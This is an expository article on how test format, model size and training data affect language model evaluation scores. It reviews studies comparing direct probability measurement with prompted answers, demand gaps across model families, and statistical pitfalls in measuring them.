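# Model size, training data and sensitivity to evaluation format in language models

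## What a test score measures: ability, format and scale

A language model is a program that predicts text, and researchers compare such models by their scores on sets of questions with known answers. A score depends on both what the model has learned and the form of the test, because a model may have learned a fact and still fail to give it as a letter, a number or a sentence. Psychologists use the term *task demand* for a challenge in a test that is not part of the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that such demands lower the scores of small and lightly trained models more than those of strong ones. Changing the format can therefore change a model's score and the apparent gap between two models.

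### One question in four formats

ARC-Easy is a collection of real grade-school science questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, uses this one as an example: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the answer is iron.

A language model reads and predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call this probability, P(token | context), the fundamental unit of the model's computation. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "quartz" splits into two tokens,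 and the first has probability 0.02 and the second has probability 0.9 given the first, the whole word has probability 0.018. To produce text, software uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

| Format | What the model receives | What the tester reads out | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | The question and the word "Answer:", with no list of options | The probability of each option's text in that position, one option at a time | "iron" gets the highest value |
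| Letter format | The question, the options labelled A to D, and "Answer:" | The probabilities of the four letters | "B" gets the highest value |
| Production | The question and "Answer:" | The text the model writes | The text names iron |
| Metalinguistic prompt | A request for the word most likely to come next after "Earth's core is primarily composed of" | The probability of each option after that request | "iron" gets the highest value |

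The cloze format reads slightly oddly, because the question refers to "the following materials" and none follow. It also doesn't work with options such as "none of the above", and testers usually have to correct for the length of the answers. Its advantage is that the model only has to continue a text, which is what it was trained to do. The letter format requires one more step, called *symbol binding*, in which the model links the answer "iron" to the letter B. In the production format, the tester needs a marking rule to decide, for example, whether "iron and nickel" is acceptable, and the result depends partly on how the software picks tokens.

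A *metalinguistic prompt* asks the model about language. The wording in the table is adapted from a prompt that Hu and Frank used with passages of prose. They set no pass mark and used the log probability of the right word as the score. As a control, the tester can drop the request, feed in only "Earth's core is primarily composed of", and read off the probability of "iron", a method called *direct probability measurement*. Hu and Levy illustrate the contrast with the words "The keys to the cabinet". The tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" straight after those words, or after a prompt that quotes them and asks what comes next. A model that responded perfectly to the prompt would give the same probabilities both times, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

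The choice of format can greatly change the measured gap between two models. Gu and colleagues collected results on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, for models released in 2023 and 2024. With cloze scoring and 25 worked examples in the prompt, Llama2-13B scored 59.4% and Llama3-8B scored 60.2%. In letter format, also with 25 examples, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%. Both models did better in letter format, presumably because it lets a model see the options side by side, but Llama3-8B, the stronger model, gained far more.

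*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) compared very small models, with one billion parameters each, and all of them scored at chance on two sets of exam questions in letter format. The main comparison left those scores out and used the probability of the right answer, expressed in *bits per byte*. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability divided by the answer's length in bytes, and lower is better. If a model gives "iron" a probability of 1/16, that is 4 bits over 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte.

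### Base models, instruction training and the two axes of scale

Most of the experiments on format use *base models*, which have learned only to predict the next token of text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable results. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage for one family of open models in *Olmo 3*. They turned base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters into "Instruct" versions, which answer briefly, and "Think" versions, which write out their reasoning first.

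The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear than the names suggest. The Olmo 3 base models went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions, reasoning traces and question-and-answer material. They were still trained to predict the next token, but many of the texts looked like tests. The finished base models score 89.2% (7 billion parameters) and 94.7% (32 billion) on ARC questions in letter format. To choose the training data, however, Ettinger and colleagues ran trials on models of only 30 million parameters. Models trained with so little compute tend to score at chance on multiple choice, so the team scored them in bits per byte on a separate, easier suite.

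Two numbers describe the scale of a model. *Parameters*, written N, are the adjustable values inside it, and *training tokens*, written D, measure the text it has processed in training. Together they give a rough estimate of the arithmetic that training took, the *training compute* C:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) explains the factor of six. To process one token, the model uses each of its N parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose main training stage covered 5.93 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

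The approximation is weakest for small models. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters in N. These parameters form the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. They make up a larger share of a small model, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that ignoring them can bias estimates for small models.

A smaller model can be trained on more text than a larger one. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models apply the same formula to several real but unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. Another has 0.6 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³. The second model has less than a sixth of the parameters but took over 70% more compute to train. "Weaker model" can therefore mean fewer parameters, less text or both, and an experiment that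 varies only one of these provides little evidence about the effect of the other.

### Competence and performance

People suspected that tests could understate ability long before language models existed. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, which is what a system knows, from *performance*, which is what it does when called on to use that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to artificial neural networks. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a heavily nested sentence may know the grammar but has run short of memory. An English speaker who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they know no Mandarin does lack the knowledge, though the failure can look the same from the outside.

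Developmental psychologists often meet this problem, because infants can do little to show what they know. Most children say their first words around their first birthday. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, tested 33 infants aged 6 to 9 months. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of two pictures, such as a banana and some hair, while the parent named one of them and a camera tracked the infant's gaze. For that pair, for example, the researchers took the share of time the infant spent looking at the hair when the parent said "hair" and subtracted the share when the parent said "banana", to cancel out any preference for one picture.

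The difference averaged 7.4 percentage points and was positive for 26 of the 33 infants. No parent reported that the child could say any of the words in the test. On a checklist of 395 words, parents most often reported that the child knew none of them. Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in *Early word comprehension in infants*, repeated the finding with new items, using video clips.

Looking is easier for an infant than speaking, but it still takes some skill. In the 2012 study, scores on the gaze test stayed flat up to 13 months and rose sharply at about 14. Bergelson and Swingley speculate that older children understand the whole sentence better and realize that the session is a game of finding things. If so, the scores depended partly on skills other than knowing the words.

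Removing a demand does not always uncover an ability. Chimpanzees brought up near English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone takes this as evidence that the competence itself was missing. With language models too, it is easy to blame any low score on the format. That explanation is credible only if the model shows the ability in a less demanding format.

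Hu and Levy suggest a version of the distinction for language models in which the probabilities a model gives to sentences represent competence and its responses to prompts represent performance. Two broader terms are more useful across many kinds of test. *Latent competence* is whatever a model has learned that bears on a question, whether or not a given test shows it, and *elicited performance* is its score under a particular format and procedure. Nobody observes latent competence directly. Even reading probabilities directly is one procedure among several, although it stays very close to what the model learned to do. Firestone concedes that the theoretical status of the distinction is still disputed but defends it as useful. Advice on testing has since adopted the distinction. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, for example, cites both Firestone's argument and Hu and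 Frank's experiments among its reasons for comparing people with machines carefully.

### Demand and difficulty

A test's demands are separate from its difficulty, as arithmetic shows. Changing 47 + 38 to 4,738 + 9,867 makes the sum harder. Presenting 47 + 38 as a story about a farmer with 47 sheep who buys 38 more leaves the sum just as hard, but the model also has to find it in the story. Hu and Frank say that the size of the numbers and the range of operations set the difficulty, while word problems, pictures and real-world settings change the demands. In their account, a less demanding test measures the ability more purely without being more lenient. Some additions help, such as a story about familiar things.

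The purpose of a test determines whether a feature of a question is an extra demand or part of the ability being measured. If an examiner wants to know whether a model can turn prose into a sum, then understanding a word problem about sheep is part of that ability.

Hu and Frank admit that their notion is informal. They rated a format as less demanding when it stayed close to the training objective or narrowed the range of possible answers. They based this ranking on reasoning about the formats, not on the scores. This matters because labeling the lower-scoring format "more demanding" after seeing the results would not explain why it scored lower. The ranking can also turn out wrong. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at production than at *forced choice*, the comparison of probabilities over a fixed set of answers. They suggest this happened because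 West and colleagues used deliberately tempting wrong options.

### Demand gap, prompt sensitivity and elicitation shortfall

Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of questions under forced choice and 50% when it has to write the answers. The 30-point difference is a *demand gap*, which is a model's score under a less demanding format minus its score under a more demanding one that tests the same ability.

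Where answers are either right or wrong, Hu and Frank measure this gap in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For 80% that is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A score of 50% has log odds of zero, so the gap in the example is also 1.39. The conversion helps because percentages bunch up near the ends of the scale, where halving the number of errors may move a score by only a point or two. However, a score of exactly zero has no finite log odds, and Hu and Frank had to leave one model off a chart because its gap was infinite. The conversion also does not correct for lucky guesses. Blind guessing among four options gives 25% under forced choice and next to nothing in production, so a model with no relevant ability can still show a gap.

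*Prompt sensitivity* is how much a score changes when a prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning does not, as when "Q:" replaces "Question:" or "(A)" replaces "A." If a model's production score ranges from 46% to 53% across a dozen such variants, its sensitivity is seven points. No variant is clearly more demanding than the others, so there is no reason to expect a particular one to score higher. Gu and colleagues cite a report of accuracy differences of up to 80% from formatting and choice of examples alone. A demand gap measured with one wording per format may therefore partly reflect the wording chosen. Hu and Frank used a single wording for each metalinguistic task, but note that Hu and Levy found similar results with three.

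*Elicitation* means bringing out ability a model already has, through better prompts, worked examples, light further training, written-out reasoning or tools. If a determined effort at elicitation raises a model's score from 50% to 88%, ordinary testing fell 38 points short. A better method might raise the score further. But 88% may also overstate the ability the model already had, because further training and tools can add ability as well as reveal it. The shortfall can be large even when the demand gap is zero. For example, a model may fail equally under two ordinary formats, one less demanding than the other, and still succeed after a few worked examples.

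## The main experiments: small models lose more when a test demands more

By 2023 linguists were drawing broad conclusions about models from their answers to questions about sentences. One group asked GPT-3 which sentences were grammatical and concluded from its answers that it did not understand even common words. Hu and Levy suspected that the method was at fault, because a model might give the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability and still answer wrongly when asked which sentence is better. They compared the two methods on the same material. Hu and Frank then used such comparisons to test whether direct questioning, the more demanding method, lowers the scores of small models more than those of large ones.

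### Asking a model and measuring it

Hu and Levy gave six models four tests. In the first, the model had to predict the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large". This test used 384 simple sentences of this kind and 222 openings of news articles from March 2023, which were almost certainly too recent to be in the models' training data. The second test used 395 pairs in which only one ending made sense. For example, an archer can release an arrow but not an interview. The last two used 735 pairs of sentences in which one was ungrammatical, such as "Every child have studied". In one, the model had to answer yes or no about each sentence separately. In the other, it saw both sentences and had to give the number of the better one.

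For every item, the researchers measured probabilities directly and also tried three metalinguistic prompts: a short question before the sentence, an instruction addressed to "a helpful writing assistant", and a longer question after the sentence. The direct measurement nearly always gave the best score. Across items, the strength of a model's preference under a prompt correlated imperfectly with its strength in the direct measurement, and the correlation weakened as the task or the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

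The gap in the yes-or-no test also arises partly because the direct method always compares two sentences, whereas the yes-or-no prompt shows only one. When the prompt showed both, accuracy rose for every model that had scored above chance. Showing both sentences therefore makes the comparison fairer, and the direct method was still more accurate under that condition in English.

Hu and Levy also ran a smaller set of tests in Mandarin on one model, GPT-3.5. There the direct method did worse than the prompts in the two-sentence comparison, scoring about 0.6 against 0.8. They suggest that a model built mainly for English may handle a Chinese sentence badly on its own and do better once a prompt has supplied some Chinese text. If so, direct measurement can also add demands to a test.

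These experiments could not isolate the effect of model size. Three of the models were versions of Flan-T5 with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, all trained on instructions. The other three came from OpenAI and differed in their training. Two days before the paper's acceptance, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of one of its newer models, which this method needs, so researchers continuing this work had to rely on open models.

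### Thirteen base models

Hu and Frank tested two rival predictions on 13 base models from five families. If weak models lack an ability, they should do badly in any format, and the demand gap should be small. If the format keeps them from showing the ability, the gap should be large in weak models and shrink as models improve.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion | 207 billion |
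| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 3 trillion (1B), 2.5 trillion (7B) |
| Gemma | 2 and 7 billion | 2 trillion (2B), 6 trillion (7B) |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 2 trillion |
| Mistral | 7 billion | Unknown |

Only Pythia and Llama-2 keep the amount of training text the same across sizes. The larger Gemma trained on three times as much text as the smaller one and used about ten times the compute, by the 6ND formula. If the gap narrows between those two models, either size or text could be responsible. In OLMo, the smaller model trained on slightly more text, which should work against the prediction if it has any effect. Mistral comes in only one size, so it can't be compared within its family.

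#### Writing the answer or choosing it

The first contrast was between production and forced choice. One of its two tasks was a set of digit puzzles, which test reasoning by analogy. The model receives groups of digits in square brackets, and the text stops where the last group should begin.

| First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
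| 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The answer is 8 2 3. The middle digit stays the same along a row, and in each row the first digits are 1, 5 and 8 in some order and the last digits are 2, 3 and 7. In the production test, the researchers cut off the model's text at the closing bracket and checked whether it contained the right digits. In the forced-choice test, they summed the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer on a fixed list and took the answer with the highest total as the model's choice.

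Both scores come from the same probabilities, but production is harder because the correct answer must be more likely than every other possible answer, not just those on the list. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 8 2 3, a probability of 0.10, no other answer on the list more than 0.05, and some unlisted answer 0.20. The model passes under forced choice, but software that always writes the most likely answer gets the puzzle wrong.

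The second task used *cognitive reflection problems*, which have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much does the coat cost? The right answer is $1.50. The tempting answer is $3, but then the chair alone would cost $13. Under forced choice, the researchers compared only the right and tempting answers, using the average log probability per token because the answers differ in length. They marked the written answers by hand as correct, tempting or neither.

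In both tasks, the gap in log odds tended to shrink as models grew. It shrank in every family with more than one size except Pythia, where it stayed roughly flat. On the digit puzzles, larger models also scored higher under both formats, as one would expect if size improves both ability and handling of the format.

The reflection problems are much weaker evidence. Scores on them did not improve with model size. The larger models strongly favored the tempting answer, while the small ones gave the right answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but gave far more to odd answers that were neither. The gaps on these problems can reflect effects that have little to do with hidden ability. With only two answers to choose from, lucky guesses alone can give a small model a large gap, and the larger models' bias toward the tempting answer lowers their forced-choice score, which narrows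 their gap.

#### A prompt or a direct measurement

The second contrast repeated the comparison between metalinguistic prompts and direct measurement, now across model sizes. For word prediction, Hu and Frank used LAMBADA, a collection of short passages whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. One passage describes an outdoor breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water, and ends with "It almost made up for the lack of coffee". The direct score is the log probability of "coffee" after the rest of the passage. For the metalinguistic score, the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" comes before the passage, and "coffee" is scored as the continuation after the word "Prediction". If the metalinguistic score is lower by 2.3, the prompt has cut the probability of the right word to about a tenth.

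The grammar task used 650 sentence pairs from BLiMP, where the sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical feature, and a smaller set built from material in the earlier dispute over GPT-3. One BLiMP pair is "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A model passes the direct test if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. In the prompted test, the model is given both sentences and a question about which is more grammatically correct, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the answers "1" and "2". They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always favors "1" scores 50%.

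The direct method generally did better in both tasks, and its lead shrank as models got larger. In grammar, though, the gap stayed fairly flat for Pythia and OLMo. Those models scored close to 50% when prompted at every size tested, and their direct scores barely changed. The gap cannot close until a model starts to do better on the harder format, and Hu and Frank suggest that in these families this might happen only at larger sizes. They also point out that Pythia was trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

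Among the families with equal training text, Llama-2 fits the prediction but Pythia does not. The evidence for an effect of size alone therefore comes largely from three Llama-2 models, with some support from OLMo on the reasoning tasks.

LAMBADA and BLiMP were both public before the models' training cutoffs, so some models may have trained on them. Hu and Frank are not very worried, because they study the difference between two scores and see no strong reason why exposure should favor one method. This is debatable for LAMBADA, because a model that has memorized a passage has memorized it as running text. The direct method feeds in the passage in that form, while the prompt puts "Prediction" between the passage and its last word.

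#### The statistics

To test whether the gap really depends on size, Hu and Frank fitted a regression to the individual answers. Its form was:

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × size + c × method + d × size × method

Let *method* be 0 for the less demanding format and 1 for the more demanding one. The demand gap in log odds is then −(c + d × size), which is positive at any size where the demanding format lowers the log odds. If d is positive, the gap shrinks as models grow. The regression allowed all four coefficients to differ between families. For word prediction, the researchers used the log probability of the right word as the outcome instead.

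The table gives the results for d, the interaction between size and method. It also gives the equivalent results for training length, which come from a separate experiment on one model. Both z and t are the estimate divided by its standard error.

| Task | Size × method | Training steps × method |
|---|---|---|
| Digit puzzles | z = 2.631, p = 0.009 | z = 2.639, p = 0.008 |
| Reflection problems | Not significant | Not run |
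| Word prediction | t = 7.654, p = 0.005 | t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 |
| Grammar | z = 1.995, p = 0.0461 | Not run |

Three of the four tests on size pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but the grammar result only just does. A standard correction for running four tests would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which the digit puzzles and word prediction would still pass but grammar would not. An interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement, such as log odds or percentage points.

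Another weakness is that each metalinguistic task had only one wording, and a different wording might change the slope. Hu and Levy had found a gap with three wordings, but they did not look at how it changes with size.

### One model during training

Comparing model families mixes the effects of size, training text and design. The training experiment avoids this by following a single model. Hu and Frank ran the digit puzzles and LAMBADA on ten saved copies of OLMo 7B from different points in its training, including the finished version. Every copy has the same design and number of parameters, so only the amount of training differs.

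On LAMBADA, the direct score rose quickly and then leveled off, while the score under the prompt kept climbing. The model had learned most of what it would learn about predicting these words well before it could predict them in response to a question. On the digit puzzles, accuracy early in training rose more steeply under forced choice than in production, so someone who tested only written answers would have concluded that the ability appeared later.

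This is the cleanest result in the paper, although it comes from one training run. The t of 24.41 reflects a large number of passages, and it shows that the pattern is real in OLMo 7B, but not how common it is elsewhere. The researchers left out the other two tasks because even the finished model did badly on them in the more demanding format, so there would have been little improvement to track.

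### The grammar result in later models

The grammar result, statistically the weakest of the three significant ones, has since received the most support. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned. It used 1,048 sentence pairs and eight prompts, so its findings don't depend on a single wording. Models below 70 billion parameters did better by direct measurement, while models of 70 billion or more did better when prompted.

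In their regression, ten times as many parameters raise the odds of a correct answer by about 7% under direct measurement and by nearly 80% under the prompts. Small models already scored high under direct measurement, so almost all of the benefit of size was in answering the prompts. The regression treats every answer as independent, even though thousands came from the same model, so its p-value of less than 0.0001 probably overstates the certainty.

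Song and colleagues also ran a version of the word prediction test that compared the real last word of a sentence with a random word of similar frequency. Small models again did better by direct measurement, and large ones were close to perfect with either method. This held for both Wikipedia and news articles from late October 2024. Most of the models' training data ended before those articles appeared, so memorized text is unlikely to explain why direct measurement gave better results.

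In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended the grammar comparison to 101 languages and six model families. Llama 3 is from 2024, and the other five families are from 2025 or 2026. The 121,305 sentence pairs all concern agreement, as in "The points system acts" and "The points system act". Chen and Jumelet asked each model which sentence was correct and told it to respond only with 1 or 2. The next table gives the demand gap for base models, averaged over the seven languages with the most text on the web, which include English, Russian and Spanish.

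| Family | Parameters (billions) | Demand gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 47, 27, 12, 7 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 26, 31 | 44, 16, 5, 0 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8 | 45, 41, 35 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 30 | 38, 22, 12, −3, 3, 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9, 35 | 23, 18, 5, 0, 1 |

The smallest Gemma 3 model prefers the right English sentence 98.7% of the time when measured directly, but its prompt score averages 49.6% over all 101 languages, which is no better than guessing. The largest Gemma 3 model scores only slightly higher in English by the direct method, at 99.2%, yet its gap between direct and prompt scores is only 7 points over the seven languages. As Song and colleagues also found, the gap narrows because larger models handle the prompt better.

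However, size does not predict the gap well across model families. Llama 3 has a gap of 35 points at 8 billion parameters, while Qwen 3.5 has a gap of only 5 points at 4 billion. Differences in training presumably explain this, but the developers have not released their training data. Qwen 3's gap does not shrink smoothly with size. It is negative at 8 billion parameters, due in large part to a lower direct score, which averages 72.2% over all languages, compared with 77.3% for the 4-billion model.

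Instruction training does not reliably remove the gap. The instruction-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model averages 50.7% on the prompt, far below the base model's 70.2%, and its gap in the seven best-supplied languages is 43 points. Chen and Jumelet switched off the model's option to write out its reasoning before answering, so its results apply only to immediate answers.

Languages with little text on the web are a useful check because the models lack much of the ability in them. In the 36 languages with the least text, including Gothic and Abkhazian, the gap for Gemma 3 base models is about 12 points at both 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. Even the largest model scores only 66.7% by direct measurement, so it has little knowledge that a demanding format could hide. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model handles the format well or that it knows too little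 for the format to matter, and only the scores themselves distinguish the two.

Chen and Jumelet test one grammatical phenomenon with one prompt per language. Their results support the contrast between prompts and direct measurement but provide no evidence about production and forced choice or about what happens during training.

### When the prompt does better

In several of these studies, prompted scores beat direct measurement by more than chance, which could not happen if a prompt only added an obstacle. The largest models tested by Song and colleagues did better when prompted, and so did the instruction-trained Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters, by about 7 points in the seven best-resourced languages. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how strongly words hint at further meanings, as "some" hints at "not all". It found that metalinguistic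 prompts generally beat direct probability there too, although no one wording was consistently best.

One possible reason is that a bare sentence leaves out useful context. Chen and Jumelet put a short statement in front of each sentence, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German". They asked the model no question and still compared the probabilities of the two sentences. Averaged over the largest base model of each family, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.0%. In the instruction-trained models, accuracy improved mainly for languages with little text on the web. This fits Hu and Levy's explanation of their Mandarin result.

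Direct measurement is therefore a good low-demand format for English grammar and for predicting words, where it matches what the model was trained to do. It is less clearly suitable for other languages or for questions of meaning. A tester who assumes that it always comes closest to the model's competence will sometimes underestimate the model.

### Failing a memory test by doing the wrong task

A model's wrong answers can show how it failed, which a low score alone does not. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) examined models' wrong answers on the *n-back* task, a standard test of human working memory. (This is Xiaoyang Hu, not the Jennifer Hu of the earlier studies.) The subject sees letters one at a time and must decide whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. In the 2-back version, the third letter of k, a, k is a match.

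Gong and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 did much worse as n rose from 1 to 3, and concluded that its working memory holds about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis reused their 50 sequences of 24 letters and gave each model instructions and a complete worked example. The model had to name the earlier letter as well as say whether it matched, so the researchers could see which letter it had used. The table gives the share of answers that named the correct letter.

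| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Every model was perfect at 1-back, so all of them could follow the answer format and compare two letters. The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, kept doing 1-back when told to do 2-back. It almost always named the immediately preceding letter. A person who made this mistake so consistently would seem to have misunderstood the instructions.

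Hu and Lewis checked this by writing out full sets of answers to the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back tasks and measuring the probability each model assigned to them. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B gave the 1-back answers the highest probability, even after the worked example. Gemma 2 27B did the same with instructions alone but favored the 2-back answers once the example was added. Llama 3.1 70B favored the 2-back answers from the instructions alone. In a separate trial, the researchers corrected Qwen after each of ten short practice sequences, and it still never got two sequences in a row right.

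Gemma 2 27B also had trouble keeping to the task. It began with mostly 2-back answers but drifted to mostly 1-back answers by about halfway through the sequence. When the researchers filled its record with 1-back mistakes, it made more of them. Its average of 0.57 therefore doesn't reflect a steady memory limit or a steady misunderstanding of the task.

The experiment was not designed to isolate size. The models were instruction-tuned and came from different generations, and Qwen 1.5 32B did far worse at 2-back than the smaller Gemma 2 27B. The best comparison is within Llama 3.1, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.14 at 2-back and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.99.

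The errors don't rule out a memory problem either. A model that has trouble retrieving a letter from two steps back might use the last one instead, and so give the same answers as a model that misunderstood the task. Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding explains the poor scores "at least in part". In another variation, they had the models write out the current letter and each of the earlier ones before answering. Scores improved markedly, even for the weakest models, which now lagged only slightly at 3-back. But this format both spells out the task and puts a fresh copy of the needed letters into the text, so the improvement could come from a clearer task or from a lighter load on memory.

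## Why the same demand can cost a weak model more

In Hu and Frank's experiments, the demand gap mostly shrank as models grew. One explanation is that larger models are better at handling a demanding format. Another is that the format hinders every model equally, and the effect only looks smaller in a strong model because of the scale researchers use for scores. Hu and Frank lean toward the first explanation. They suggest that a model with more parameters may be better able to interpret a question about language, or to retain an intermediate result while other text intervenes.

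### Knowing the answer and handling the format

The arithmetic below is an illustration and does not come from any experiment. Suppose every question on a test has four options. Let k be the chance that a language model knows the answer and s the chance that it handles the format. If it does both, it answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses, and is right a quarter of the time. If knowing and handling are independent, then:

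accuracy = sk + 0.25 × (1 − sk) = 0.25 + 0.75sk

In the less demanding format, let s be 1, so that only knowledge matters.

| Model | k | s in the demanding format | Less demanding format | Demanding format | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, poor at the format | 0.4 | 0.1 | 55% | 28% | 27 points |
| Large, good at the format | 0.8 | 0.95 | 85% | 82% | 3 points |
| Small, fair at the format | 0.4 | 0.5 | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
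| Large, fair at the format | 0.8 | 0.5 | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

When both models are fair at the format, the large one loses twice as many points because it has more correct answers to lose when it fails to handle the format. The gap equals 0.75k(1 − s), so it grows with k if s stays the same. Under this formula, the gap can shrink while k grows only if format handling improves a good deal. If k doubles, the failure rate 1 − s must fall by more than half. For the small model with s = 0.1, s would have to rise above 0.55.

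A model with none of the tested knowledge scores 25% in both formats, so it has no gap. The gap should therefore rise at first, as models gain knowledge that the format hides, and fall later. If s equaled k at every model size, the gap would be 12 points at k = 0.2, about 19 at k = 0.5 and 12 again at k = 0.8. An experiment that covers only part of this range could find a growing, flat or shrinking gap. The small gaps that Chen and Jumelet found in languages with little text on the web would be at the low end of the range.

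Larger models might handle formats better because a demanding format adds steps, and a weak model is more likely to get each one wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten simple additions that count as one question. Each addition is as easy as it would be alone, but one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets each sum right 90% of the time gets all ten right about 35% of the time. At 99% per sum, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time.

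### A constant cost in log odds

If a demanding format lowers every model's log odds of a right answer by one unit, it divides the odds by about 2.7. A model at 50% then falls to 27%, a loss of 23 points, while a model at 95% falls to 87.5%, a loss of 7.5. In this example, the strong model loses less accuracy because it started with a higher score, not because format handling improved with scale.

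A model at 5% would fall to 2%, a gap of only 3 points. A constant penalty would therefore also make the gap in percentage points rise and then fall, so finding that pattern in real data would not show which explanation is right.

How much more the weaker model loses on the ten additions depends heavily on the scale. Requiring all ten to be correct lowers its score by 55 percentage points and the stronger model's by 9. In log odds, the drops are much closer, at 2.8 and 2.3.

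Hu and Frank do not explain why they measured the gap in log odds, but there is a good reason to do so. Their regression for right-or-wrong answers works in log odds, so if the added demand lowered every model's log odds by the same amount, the gap would be constant and their interaction coefficient d would be zero. The coefficient differed significantly from zero for the digit puzzles and, narrowly, for grammar, so an equal drop in log odds does not fit all their data. For word prediction they used log probability, which drops equally when the prompt divides the probability of the right word by the same factor in every model. The results did not fit that either.

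This reasoning assumes that log odds are the right scale, so that an improvement from 50% to 73% is about equal to one from 88% to 95%. The assumption is convenient, but it may not hold for language models.

### Guessing, floors and ceilings

Ordinary log odds also take no account of guessing, and the resulting error can go in either direction.

When both formats offer the same options, guessing shrinks the measured gap between them most for weak models. Suppose that, on a four-option test, the harder format lowers the log odds of *knowing* an answer by one unit for every model. For models that know 12%, 50% and 95% of the answers in the easier format, the log odds of their scores fall by 0.25, 0.70 and 0.98. The measured gap therefore grows with ability even though the format's effect on knowing is constant. In Hu and Frank's grammar test, guessing scores 50% under both methods, so it should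 have worked against the pattern they found, which makes their marginal result a little more convincing.

Production and forced choice have the opposite problem, because lucky guesses help only under forced choice. Consider two models that handle both formats perfectly. One knows 40% of the answers, so it scores 55% when choosing among four options and 40% when writing the answer. The other knows 80% and scores 85% and 80%. The gap falls from 15 points to 5, or from 0.61 to 0.35 in log odds, even though both models handle the formats equally well. Hu and Frank describe no correction for guessing, so lucky guesses may explain part of the trend in their digit puzzles. Domingue (2022) warns more generally that a regression tends to produce spurious interactions when its assumptions do not match how the outcome behaves.

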